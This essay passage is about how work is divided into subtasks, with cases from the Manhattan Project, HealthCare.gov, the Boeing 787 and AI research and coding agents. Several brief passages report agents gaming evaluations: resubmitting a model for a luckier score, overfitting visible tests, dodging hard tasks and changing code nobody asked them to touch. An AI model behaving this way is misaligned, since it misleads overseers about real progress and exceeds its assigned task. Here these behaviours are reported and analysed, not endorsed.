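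This is a serious charge, because the missing conclusion was the reason to have a large project. But Szilard cannot have known how quickly the Americans would have reached it if they had been free to talk. Lewis notes that before the British shared their results, hardly anyone in the United States had studied how neutrons move through a mass of uranium, and a good estimate of the amount needed depended on such study. If so, Szilard, Fermi and Urey had to do more than combine what they already knew. Szilard was also not a neutral witness. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that he openly opposed Groves's rule, and that Groves drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war.

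The Manhattan Project succeeded under Groves's rule, but it relied on exceptions to it. In 1943, before Los Alamos was ready, the physicist Robert Wilson sent Feynman to Chicago to learn about the bomb. Wilson told him to go to each group, say he was coming to work with them, have them explain a problem until he could start on it, and then move on to the next group. Feynman felt guilty about leaving without helping, but he did give one group a method that solved in half an hour a problem they had worked on for three months. Visiting the groups this way was probably about the quickest way to learn how the pieces of the project fit together, and Groves's rule would have kept most people from doing it.

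### HealthCare.gov and its two missing integrators

Groves at least knew that bringing the pieces together was his job. On 1 October 2013, the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in most states could compare and buy health insurance. Six people managed to enrol that day. For each visitor, the site had to create an account, check their identity, income and citizenship with several government agencies, work out what financial help they could get, and send their choice to an insurer.

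The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had divided the work among 33 companies. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2015 that CMS had not appointed a lead integrator. CMS thought of CGI Federal, which built the main part of the site, as the integrator, but the company did not see its role that way. A CGI executive had told Congress in October 2013 that CMS was the integrator and was responsible for making the whole system work.

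Either of them would have had trouble doing the job. The contractors testified that tests of the entire system began only in the last two weeks before the launch. A late decision also required visitors to create an account before they could look at insurance plans. QSSI, which supplied the registration software, told Congress that this probably sent far more people through registration at the same time. Reordering the pages changed how much work one component had to do. To see the problem coming, somebody had to know about both the decision and the component's capacity.

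In a 2016 case study, the inspector general put the most weight on the lack of clear leadership. CMS received 18 documented warnings between 2011 and 2013, but its managers did not recognise how bad things had become. So people knew parts of the problem, but nobody with the authority to act had put those parts together.

The repair is better evidence than the failure, because much else stayed the same, including how well the companies wrote their own components. In late October the government made QSSI the general contractor, responsible for coordinating the others. Government staff and contractors began to work as one team, tracking the site's performance together and deciding each day what to fix first. By 1 December they had made more than 400 fixes, and the site could handle 50,000 people at once. They also had help from outside engineers and additional hardware, so better integration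 does not explain all of the improvement.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing had more experience of integration than almost any other company when it launched the 787 airliner in 2004. On earlier aircraft, it had designed most of the structure in detail and had suppliers build parts to its drawings. For the 787, it gave much more of the work to about 50 main partners. Many of them designed whole sections, chose their own suppliers and were supposed to deliver the sections with the wiring and pipes already installed. In a 2009 study of the programme, Tang and Zimmerman report that Boeing outsourced about 70% of the aircraft, compared with 35–50% of the 737, and planned to assemble the finished sections in three days.

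So each partner integrated its own section, and Boeing integrated the sections. The first 787, which Boeing presented in July 2007, was mostly an empty shell, partly held together by temporary fasteners. Sections had arrived with much work unfinished, and Boeing's mechanics had to finish it without the parts or records they needed. The first airline received its aircraft in September 2011, more than three years late.

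Some partners had never managed a section of this kind with so many suppliers of their own. Boeing mainly lacked a reliable picture of what was happening further down the supply chain. Tang and Zimmerman describe how Vought, which made part of the fuselage in South Carolina, hired another company to coordinate its suppliers without informing Boeing. Suppliers were meant to record their progress in a shared computer system, but some did not enter accurate information in time. Boeing's engineers could have understood the problems if they had known about them. Kotha and Srikanth (2013) describe how Boeing later paid to get this knowledge back by opening a control centre that monitored suppliers around the clock and buying the South Carolina plants where much of the trouble had been.

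The delay had other causes besides outsourcing. The 787 was the first large airliner with a fuselage made mostly of carbon-fibre composites, and Boeing's machinists were on strike for eight weeks in 2008. But Boeing had been warned specifically about outsourcing. In a 2001 internal paper, its engineer L. J. Hart-Smith argued that a company that hands work to suppliers has to spend more on planning how the parts will fit and on helping the suppliers, or the problems will turn up in final assembly.

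### Why engine makers know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers outsourced differently. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied how the three largest, General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, handled the systems that control an engine's fuel supply. These systems were hydraulic and mechanical at first and later became digital. The engine makers left much of the detailed design and manufacture to suppliers, but they kept engineers who understood the technology and continued to research it.

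Part of their answer is that nobody can predict all the ways an engine's parts will affect each other. In an invented example, a new compressor stalls if the fuel supply rises too quickly. The supplier of the control system can slow the response, but then the pilot waits longer for full power. Someone has to decide whether to change the control system, the compressor or the required response time, and neither supplier's specification contains the answer.

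The other part is that technologies develop at different speeds. Electronics improved much faster than the mechanical parts of the engine. An engine maker that knew only how to order a control system to its old specification would have kept ordering the same thing and missed what digital control made possible in the rest of the engine. Brusoni and colleagues think a firm can simply buy a part when the connections between parts are predictable and the technologies advance at similar speeds. De Prony's computers were in roughly this position, since the planners knew exactly how each sheet related to the others and those relationships weren't going to change.

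The study covers only one industry and three firms that remained successful, so it cannot show what happens to an engine maker that gives up this knowledge. It is consistent with Colfer and Baldwin's finding that firms that knew more than their own tasks required did well. A firm may also have difficulty keeping such knowledge for decades without making the part.

### What the integrators knew, and when they learned it

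The integrators' most useful knowledge was often about how one part of a project affected another, such as that water changes how much uranium is safe, or that a new order of pages puts a load on the registration software. No single subtask contained these facts, because each fact involved two subtasks, and better work on the subtasks would not have produced them. The people at Oak Ridge could have handled their containers with perfect care and still have put too much uranium in one place.

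De Prony's mathematicians had all the knowledge they needed at the start. In the other projects, people started with general knowledge of the field and learned the particulars as they worked. Segrè had understood slow neutrons for years before he went to Oak Ridge, but he had to walk through the plant to find out about the green liquid. Boeing knew how to build airliners but had to learn which supplier was behind schedule. The general knowledge had to come first, since a visitor who knew nothing about neutrons would not have seen why the liquid mattered.

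A person who plans work for AI can therefore begin without knowing every connection between the subtasks. AI workers can also make the details much easier to collect than they were for Boeing, by inspecting every piece every day and reporting what they find. But the person probably still needs general knowledge of the field. They could ask an AI to review the whole project and identify which pieces endanger each other, and it might do this better than Segrè did. That AI would then be the integrator, though, and the person would have to judge its warnings with whatever understanding of the field they had.

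## Changing the split as the work goes on

The team that repaired HealthCare.gov decided each day what to fix first. Many other projects start with a plan that divides the work in the wrong place, because nobody can see how the pieces affect each other until somebody has done a few. The planner then has to change the remaining subtasks and sometimes discard finished ones.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that planners of social policy cannot avoid changing the split as they work. They called social policy problems wicked, in contrast to tame problems such as solving an equation, where the task is clear from the start and the solver can tell when it is finished. Planners liked to understand a problem first, then gather information, then work out a solution. Rittel and Webber thought this order was impossible for a wicked problem, because what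 you need to find out depends on which solution you have in mind. For example, a planner who thinks poverty comes from a weak economy will study investment and jobs. If the planner later decides that it comes from a lack of skills, the plan needs a new subtask on schools.

Not all of this applies to science and engineering. Policy problems are wicked partly because people disagree about what is fair, so no answer is simply correct, whereas a scooter battery either keeps its capacity or fades. Rittel and Webber also thought that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, since a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, but a person who gives an AI a short research task can usually discard the result and try again. The difficulty about information did apply to the manager with the fading batteries, who had no reason to look up software versions without a guess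 at the cause.

### Building one to throw away

When trials take few resources, a planner can use the first one to learn where to divide the work. Brooks recommended this in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Chemical engineers, he wrote, test a process in a pilot plant between the laboratory and the factory. They might test a method of removing salt from water in a plant that makes 10,000 gallons a day before they build one that makes two million. Brooks thought that the first version of a large program was usually barely usable, and that managers could only choose between planning to throw it away and promising it to customers.

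In the 1995 edition, Brooks withdrew this advice as too simple. The advice assumed that a team would specify, build and test a whole system in that order, and then do it all again. Brooks preferred to start with a program that runs but does almost nothing, with an empty stand-in for each module, and to fill in the modules gradually. The team then has a working system at every stage, and can discover a mismatch between two modules before spending a year on them.

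A person with AI workers could similarly ask for a rough version of every piece and join them before asking for better ones. Joining the rough pieces tests the split, which checking each piece separately can't do. This way, the battery manager could have learned within a day that a subtask was missing.

### Six web projects with a fixed workflow

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied workers who had to follow somebody else's split. In crowdsourcing, where people recruit workers online, a workflow is a plan that fixes the tasks and the handovers between them in advance. The researchers followed 22 workers in six teams, each building a web project according to a workflow. They examined the workers' activity records, chats, survey answers and output.

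The workflows helped the teams coordinate but often stopped workers from changing the plan as they worked. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a summary of the study, explains that workers could not carry out better solutions even when they found them. Each person could complete a step alone, which also encouraged them to think about that step instead of the finished product.

Suppose a team is building a booking site for a dance school. The programmer who makes the pages realises that if customers paid at the door, the site would not need customer accounts. That would save a third of the work, but the designer has already drawn the account pages and left, and the next programmer's task is to build the accounts. The first programmer's task is complete when the pages match the drawings, so the programmer makes the account pages anyway.

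Retelny and colleagues suggest that fixed workflows may never be enough for complex work, which is a broad generalisation from six teams that all did web development. The word "ever" in their title depends less on those teams than on the earlier research on organisations they cite, which concluded that all sufficiently complex goals require people to adapt their plans. Every team had a workflow, so the study also cannot show how much better the teams would have done without one. 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design* notes that the structure still mattered and that the researchers wanted a balance between structure and flexibility.

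The study is a good argument against a fixed plan, but a person who reads each result before giving out the next task can change the plan. (Some of the same researchers let crowd workers rewrite the plan themselves.) An AI designer can also redraw the pages at any time, which the human designer may be unwilling to do. The planner still has to hear about the idea of paying at the door, though, and a worker told to match the drawings has no obvious place to mention it.

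### A solution with no matching parts

Subtasks can be useful even if none of their results ends up in the solution. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. Garrabrant started with smaller goals. One was to use patterns. In many fast-growing sequences, such as the powers of 2, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1. If the algorithm has no time to work out a number in such a sequence, it should give a probability of about 30% to the claim that the number begins with a 1. Another goal was to make the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%.

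Garrabrant found methods that met single goals, then methods that met several, and finally one that met them all. The final algorithm treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and sets the prices so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It has no part that deals with first digits or with consistency.

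If the algorithm priced a claim and its opposite at 45 cents each, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be certain to get $1. If it priced the bets on a first digit of 1 at 10 cents, a trader could buy all of them and collect an average of about 30 cents on each. An algorithm that keeps traders from exploiting such mistakes meets both goals, and many others.

If a planner had given each goal to a different worker and expected to combine the results, the methods would not have fit together. The attempts were useful because the people who made the later ones knew how the earlier ones worked. If AI workers had made the attempts, somebody would probably have had to study the methods as well as check whether each one met its goal.

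### AI research with a fixed target

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI agents can revise their own research plans. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) decided how to measure success before the agents started. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and revealing private information, and three to five benchmarks (standard tests with scores) for each. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had up to 48 hours to find ways to train a small model to behave better.

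In each attempt, an agent chose a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect result. A method that scored 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third therefore got

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

although the ordinary average would be 0.4. An agent could not do well by solving part of the problem and ignoring the rest. The agents posted their results where the whole team could see them.

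The agents had so many comparable scores that they could tell when to change methods. On two of the ten problems, they began by training the model on examples of good answers, then switched to training it on preferences between answers when that worked better. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that revision helps than that the agents had good ideas. Agents did no better or worse when they started from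 a researcher's idea.

People chose the benchmarks, which was an important part of the split. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They also point out that their agents have no target when a problem is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

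### AI research with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that had no such score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. One question was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data. The other was how to control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional computing power for experiments.

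The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the papers one and two points out of six, and rejected both.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but they struggled to revise their plans. The agent working on the alarm rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after small tests. It never changed direction in the remaining 100-plus hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it was looking for could exist. The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five.

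An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended accepting one, and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They rarely gave the question to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, though they could have. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The study was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report finding nothing. When the researchers repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else.

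The different kinds of feedback probably explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Chen and colleagues' agents could compare any two methods by their scores, even if the methods had nothing in common. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept learning that their paper was not good enough, but a rejection does not show which earlier decisions to undo, or whether a different approach would have done better. These agents also made only a few attempts, because each took much longer.

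### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

At OpenAI, people decide what to research and give agents some of the tasks. The company estimated that in October 2026, without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

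If so, some of the improvement came from people revising how they split the work. They had good reason to, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Dividing a task can make success less likely. If someone divides a six-hour task into two three-hour tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, both succeed only 21% of the time, compared with 35% for the undivided task. But dividing the task lets the person check the first result before assigning the second task. If they can recognise failures and retry each failed task once, with the same chance of success, each task succeeds 71% of the time and both succeed 50% of the time. Real tasks are less uniform, and an agent that fails once may well fail again for the same reason.

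People also made most of the larger decisions. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) says that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people judged which ideas and results to pursue. This may be changing. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff criticise the agents' research judgement, but say that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. An article on gentic.news reports that in research sessions at Anthropic, the best model's choice of the next step beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Recognising a dead end is harder than picking a good next step, though, and the same article lists it among the things people still did better.

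### What a revision costs

Because AI labour is cheap, planners can afford to discard finished subtasks, but somebody still has to find out which other results depended on them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others that day. Without a record of which results depend on which, a planner may have to check everything again.

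The order of the subtasks also affects how long the work takes. Suppose that building something takes ten days, and that a one-day test has a 40% chance of showing that the plan cannot work. Testing first takes an average of 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 days before you either finish or change the plan, while building first always takes 11. So it is usually faster to start with the subtasks most likely to overturn the plan, as long as the tests are good enough. The agent working on the alarm tested its approaches early, but its tests were too small to justify giving up those approaches.

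The person's time is harder to save. After each revision, they have to understand what changed and rewrite the remaining specifications, and AI workers can return results much faster than anyone can read them. Revising the plan after every result may therefore make the person the slowest part of the project, but if they wait for 50 results, they may find that most of them address the wrong question.

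### Revising from results alone

A person who sees only results can sometimes revise the plan well. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, anyone could tell from the scores which methods to drop. But agents sometimes resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these repeats reached the top three for its problem, which someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken for progress.

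Without a reliable score, a person may not notice that the plan needs revising. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI research on alignment could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The person would then trust the plan and see no reason to change it. Short summaries make this worse. A planner who read only that six approaches to the alarm had failed would probably have dropped them too, unless the summary also described how small the tests were.

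It therefore helps to ask AI workers to report how they tested something, what they assumed and what they noticed outside their task. The planner also has to know enough to use these reports. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on the alarm, objected that a few failed attempts do not prove that nothing can work. A careful reader with no background in the subject could have made the same objection. But Nguyen had spent months on the question, so it would have been much easier for him to suggest what the agent should try next.

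## How programmers split work for coding assistants

Programmers have probably split more work for AI than people in any other profession, and some of them first tried giving very short tasks to people. In microtask programming, someone describes a program, and workers who know little about it each add a small part in a few minutes.

In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2019), nine programmers built the part of a to-do list application that stores and retrieves the items. A programmer received the description of one function and looked for something it did not do yet, such as rejecting a badly written date. The programmer wrote a test for this, wrote the code and ran the test. The time limit was 15 minutes, and the median time was about four. Another programmer then reviewed the result, and the system created a new task if the function needed more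 work. The programmers completed 350 microtasks, half of them reviews, and wrote 13 functions. The researchers then ran 34 tests that the programmers had not seen, and seven failed because of four defects.

The workers needed to know very little because the client had already made the main design decisions. The researchers, who played the client, had listed 12 functions for the rest of the application to use, described what each should do, specified its inputs and outputs, and fixed the format of the data. The workers added only one function of their own. They were also slow, taking 21 hours on the tasks they completed to produce 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests.

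*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (Aghayi, 2020) describes a controlled experiment in which 28 developers worked on either microtasks or ordinary programming tasks. Aghayi reports that the microtask group started contributing sooner, finished sooner, wrote better code and had higher individual productivity, but gives no figures for these differences. Aghayi adds that microtask systems still offer little help with design, which larger programs need.

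The Japanese telecommunications company NTT tried the method on a real project, a web application for managing the closing of its accounts. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito and Aghayi, 2020) describes how a requirements engineer first spent a week on the data model, the screens and the ways people would use them. A software engineer then spent 40 hours turning this into function descriptions and microtasks. Six colleagues from other projects completed 50 microtasks when they had time to spare, and testing found only minor defects. But the software engineer wrote 64% of the code, including the parts that required the most knowledge of the project.

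When splitting the work, he struggled to put complex behaviour into words and to decide how much a worker needed to know. His 40 hours average 48 minutes per microtask, and the workers said that a typical server-side task took them 20 to 60 minutes. Describing a small task therefore seems to have taken about as long as doing it, although some of the 40 hours went into design that the project needed anyway. He could have done each task faster than the workers, but he felt that their help saved him time overall.

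Two of his descriptions could also conflict. One worker wrote a passing test that called a function with no input. Another worker then followed a second description that required the function to take input, and the first worker's test began to fail. Neither worker had made a mistake, and the failing test was the first sign of the conflict.

### From research to merging

A microtask worker relied on the description because learning the whole program would have taken too long. A coding agent can read much of a program in minutes, so programmers now usually have one explore the code before they split the work. Many use some version of a method called "research, plan, implement":

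1. An agent reads the existing code and reports which files matter for the change and how they work. The programmer corrects the report.
2. The programmer and the agent write a specification or plan. It states what should change, what must stay the same and how to tell whether the result works.
3. They cut the plan into tasks small enough for a person to review.
4. For each task, an agent changes the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.
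5. A person reviews the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Another agent may look for mistakes first.
6. The programmer merges the change into the shared code and runs all the tests again, because a change that works alone may break something else.

Dex Horthy argued in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025) that the early steps deserve the most attention, because one wrong line in a plan can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code. Choosing what the agent reads is called context engineering, which *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026) defines as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result".

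A careful specification may help the reviewer more than the agent. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared small programming tasks given to agents as ordinary requests with the same kind of tasks given with an explicit statement of the task, the agent's authority and the conditions for accepting the work. Across 64 runs and 192 reviews, the explicit statements made the results easier to review but did not make them correct more often. They might also improve the code on larger tasks, where an agent has more to misunderstand.

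Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky if the agent can see the tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other AI agents from a written requirement. The agents they built that scored 90 or more by the end of development averaged 9.9 on cases the coding agents had not seen. It therefore makes sense for the planner to hide some checks from the coding agent.

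### One feature, cut badly and well

Suppose a library wants members to be able to reserve a book that is out on loan. When the book comes back, the first person in the queue should get an email and have three days to collect it. (The example is invented.)

A bad plan gives three agents one task each, to do at the same time:

- **Database:** Store reservations.
- **Server:** Let members make reservations, and email them when the book comes back.
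- **Web page:** Add a "Reserve" button.

The database agent gives each book's record one field for the name of the member who reserved it, so a book can have only one reservation. The server agent expects a list of names, and the web page agent shows members their place in the queue. Each agent tests its work with made-up data, and all the tests pass. Cognition warned about this kind of clash in the dispute over sharing context.

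A better plan has three tasks, done in order:

| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| Members can reserve a book on loan and see their place in the queue. | Mira and Joe reserve the same book. Mira's account shows "1" and Joe's shows "2". |
| A returned book goes to the first person in the queue. | The library records the return. Mira gets an email, Joe does not, and the catalogue shows the book as reserved. |
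| An uncollected book goes to the next person. | Three days pass. Joe gets an email. |

Each of these tasks includes some work on the database, the server and the page, so a mismatch between the three shows up at once. A librarian who cannot program could carry out the checks. But the agents can't work at the same time, because each task builds on the last. The first plan would also have been reasonable if somebody had decided beforehand how to store the queue, as the client did in the microtask experiment.

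The better plan can still fail if the planner doesn't know about all the relevant code. The library's program might mark books as available in two places, one that runs when a librarian scans a return at the desk and another that runs each night to process books from the drop box outside. If the planner knows only about the desk, the second task will pass its check, but reserved books from the drop box will go straight back on the shelf. An agent could find both places if somebody asked it to search the code for everything that marks a book as available.

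### Step by step or all at once

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use an AI agent to work on 33 real problems in open-source projects. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some developers gave it the whole problem at once, while others divided the problem into steps and checked each result before asking for the next. Developers abandoned four problems for unrelated reasons and solved 16 of the other 29.

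| What the developer did | Solved if yes | Solved if no |
|---|---|---|
| Divided the problem into steps | 83% | 38% |
| Told the agent something only an expert on the project would know | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% | 33% |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% | 60% |

The developers chose their own methods, so the differences may partly reflect who they were and which problems they had. One developer used steps for problems that involved many parts of the program and handed over the simpler ones whole. If others did the same, the table understates the benefit of steps. Working in steps took more effort. Developers who did so averaged 11.0 requests per problem, compared with 7.0 for the others, and read the existing code themselves more often.

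All the developers had contributed to the project they worked on, so the study cannot show how a newcomer would have done. But knowledge of the code seemed to matter. Developers who had recently made more than ten changes to the project included expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for the others. Kumar and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which knowledge the agent will need. Developers gave more expert knowledge after seeing a first attempt, when they could tell what was missing.

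Knowing the code well does not guarantee that an agent will help, because an expert can also do the work quickly without one. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarizes another experiment from early 2025, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects. They believed AI had made them 20% more productive, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

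### What programmers kept for themselves in 2026

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents in August and September about who should do each of 19 kinds of work. The table shows seven of the results as percentages.

| Work | Mostly the person | About equally | Mostly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to release | 86 | 8 | 6 |
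| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Writing task descriptions | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46 | 26 | 28 |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27 | 30 | 43 |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |

The researchers had also studied what four well-known programmers wrote about their methods in 2025, when all four split the work themselves. By 2026, splitting was the only one of the six planning and judging tasks in the table that more respondents gave mostly to the agent than kept mostly for themselves. Respondents still wanted to decide what the pieces had to achieve. They were volunteers, and most worked in Germany, so the exact percentages mean little.

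In the survey, 34% of respondents said they would prefer to work closely with the agent throughout a familiar change in code they knew well, rather than hand over the task and judge the result. That share rose to 78% for a subtle change in an unfamiliar part of the program. One respondent described starting a larger project by sketching the structure with the agent and having it write a minimal version that was easy to understand. This person handed small, checkable tasks to other agents only after that. Programmers seem to use the agent to understand unfamiliar code well enough to split the work.

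Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed another 203 users in the same months for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The share who gave agents a lot of independence was lowest for planning (34%) and highest for testing (53%). This is consistent with the other survey, because an agent can divide a plan into pieces for review without deciding what the plan should be. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misread the task or was going the wrong way (65%), that its method was unsuitable or needlessly complex (54%), and that it had changed things nobody had asked it to touch (51%).

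Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave an agent, while differences between types of work accounted for only 2%. If there is one best way to divide work with an agent, developers had not yet agreed on it. About half the developers said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

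These developers mostly worked with one agent or a few. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a much larger experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which turns code in the programming language C into instructions a computer can carry out. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

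Carlini built the tests and the environment the agents worked in, and let the agents choose their own tasks. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a note in a shared folder. This worked well for fixing failures on hundreds of small test programs, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to build Linux, a single enormous program. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one.

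Carlini found a new way to split the work by compiling most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the system failed, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Carlini did not need to know what the bugs were, but he had to understand why the agents were getting in each other's way, and he needed a compiler that already worked.

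The project also had a known outline because C has a published standard and textbooks describe how to build a compiler for it. Still, the agents could not write one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, and late in the project their new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner thought AI was automating implementation, which made design and long-term care of the code more important.

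### Cursor's planners and workers

Willison (2026) compared the compiler to FastRender, a web browser that agents wrote for Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor described the project in January 2026. In its early experiments, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They held their claims too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor made it easier to claim tasks, the agents avoided the difficult ones and made small, safe changes.

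Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which explored the code and wrote tasks, and workers, which each finished one task without keeping track of the others. Hundreds of agents could then work on the same browser, and they wrote more than a million lines in about a week. Cursor had also tried making one agent an integrator, but it held up the rest, and the workers could resolve most conflicts themselves. This is some evidence that an integrator is unnecessary, at least when the conflicts are between changes to the same code. A browser, like a compiler, has published standards, so every worker can look up what the finished product should do.

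In the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem later in the year, a lead agent also planned the work and helpers carried out the tasks. In all three projects, people chose the goal and supplied a reliable way to check progress, but let the agents do most of the splitting, either directly or through shared notes.

### Building first and cutting afterwards

Some programmers now have an agent build an entire working feature before dividing it into small changes. In *Build Wide, Ship Narrow*, Quaresma (2026) argues that dividing the work in advance forces programmers to choose the boundaries when they know least about the problem. They don't know which pieces can be separated, or whether building the third piece will make them rethink the first. They used to accept this because reviewers need small changes and dividing a week's finished work by hand was tedious, but an agent can now do it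 in minutes.

Quaresma still plans first. An AI tool questions him about the design until he has made the important decisions. For an unusual feature, he also has colleagues discuss a written specification before any code exists. The agent then builds everything in a separate copy of the code, and he shows the working feature to the people who will use it. He waits until then to ask the agent to propose the smallest set of changes that people can review separately and merge safely one at a time.

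One of his projects replaced an old part of a program and ended up as five pull requests. Two added functions to the server, two added the pages that used them, and the last deleted the old code. Nobody had planned a separate deletion, because it only made sense once the new version was working.

In the library example, building the whole feature first would probably have revealed that the database could hold only one reservation per book. It might not have revealed the drop box problem, because a demonstration at the desk would have worked.

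This method keeps one benefit of small pieces, that people can understand what they approve, but nobody checks the agent's work until the whole feature is finished. That may be acceptable for code in a separate copy, which a programmer can throw away. It would be less acceptable if building the feature meant changing real accounts or sending real emails, or if the programmer had reason to distrust the agent.

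### Where the effort went

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured what happened when companies adopted coding agents. They used records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. By comparing firms that adopted agents at different times, they estimated that agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

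Chen and Stratton found that the firms did not complete significantly more tasks or whole projects, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. As far as they could tell, the tasks had not become larger either. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The estimates assume that, without agents, the early adopters would have developed like the other firms, and the data end before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

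Wu and colleagues' survey suggests why reviewing became the bottleneck. More than half of the developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes to many files, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produced. Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

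### What a fine split costs now

As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so programmers no longer have to cut most work into ten-minute pieces to get usable code. The models are less reliable on some kinds of work, such as the longer research tasks that OpenAI gives its agents.

When programmers split work into smaller pieces, most of the cost is their own time, because they have to describe and review every piece. The AI adds comparatively little, with Carlini's agents costing about $10 per session.

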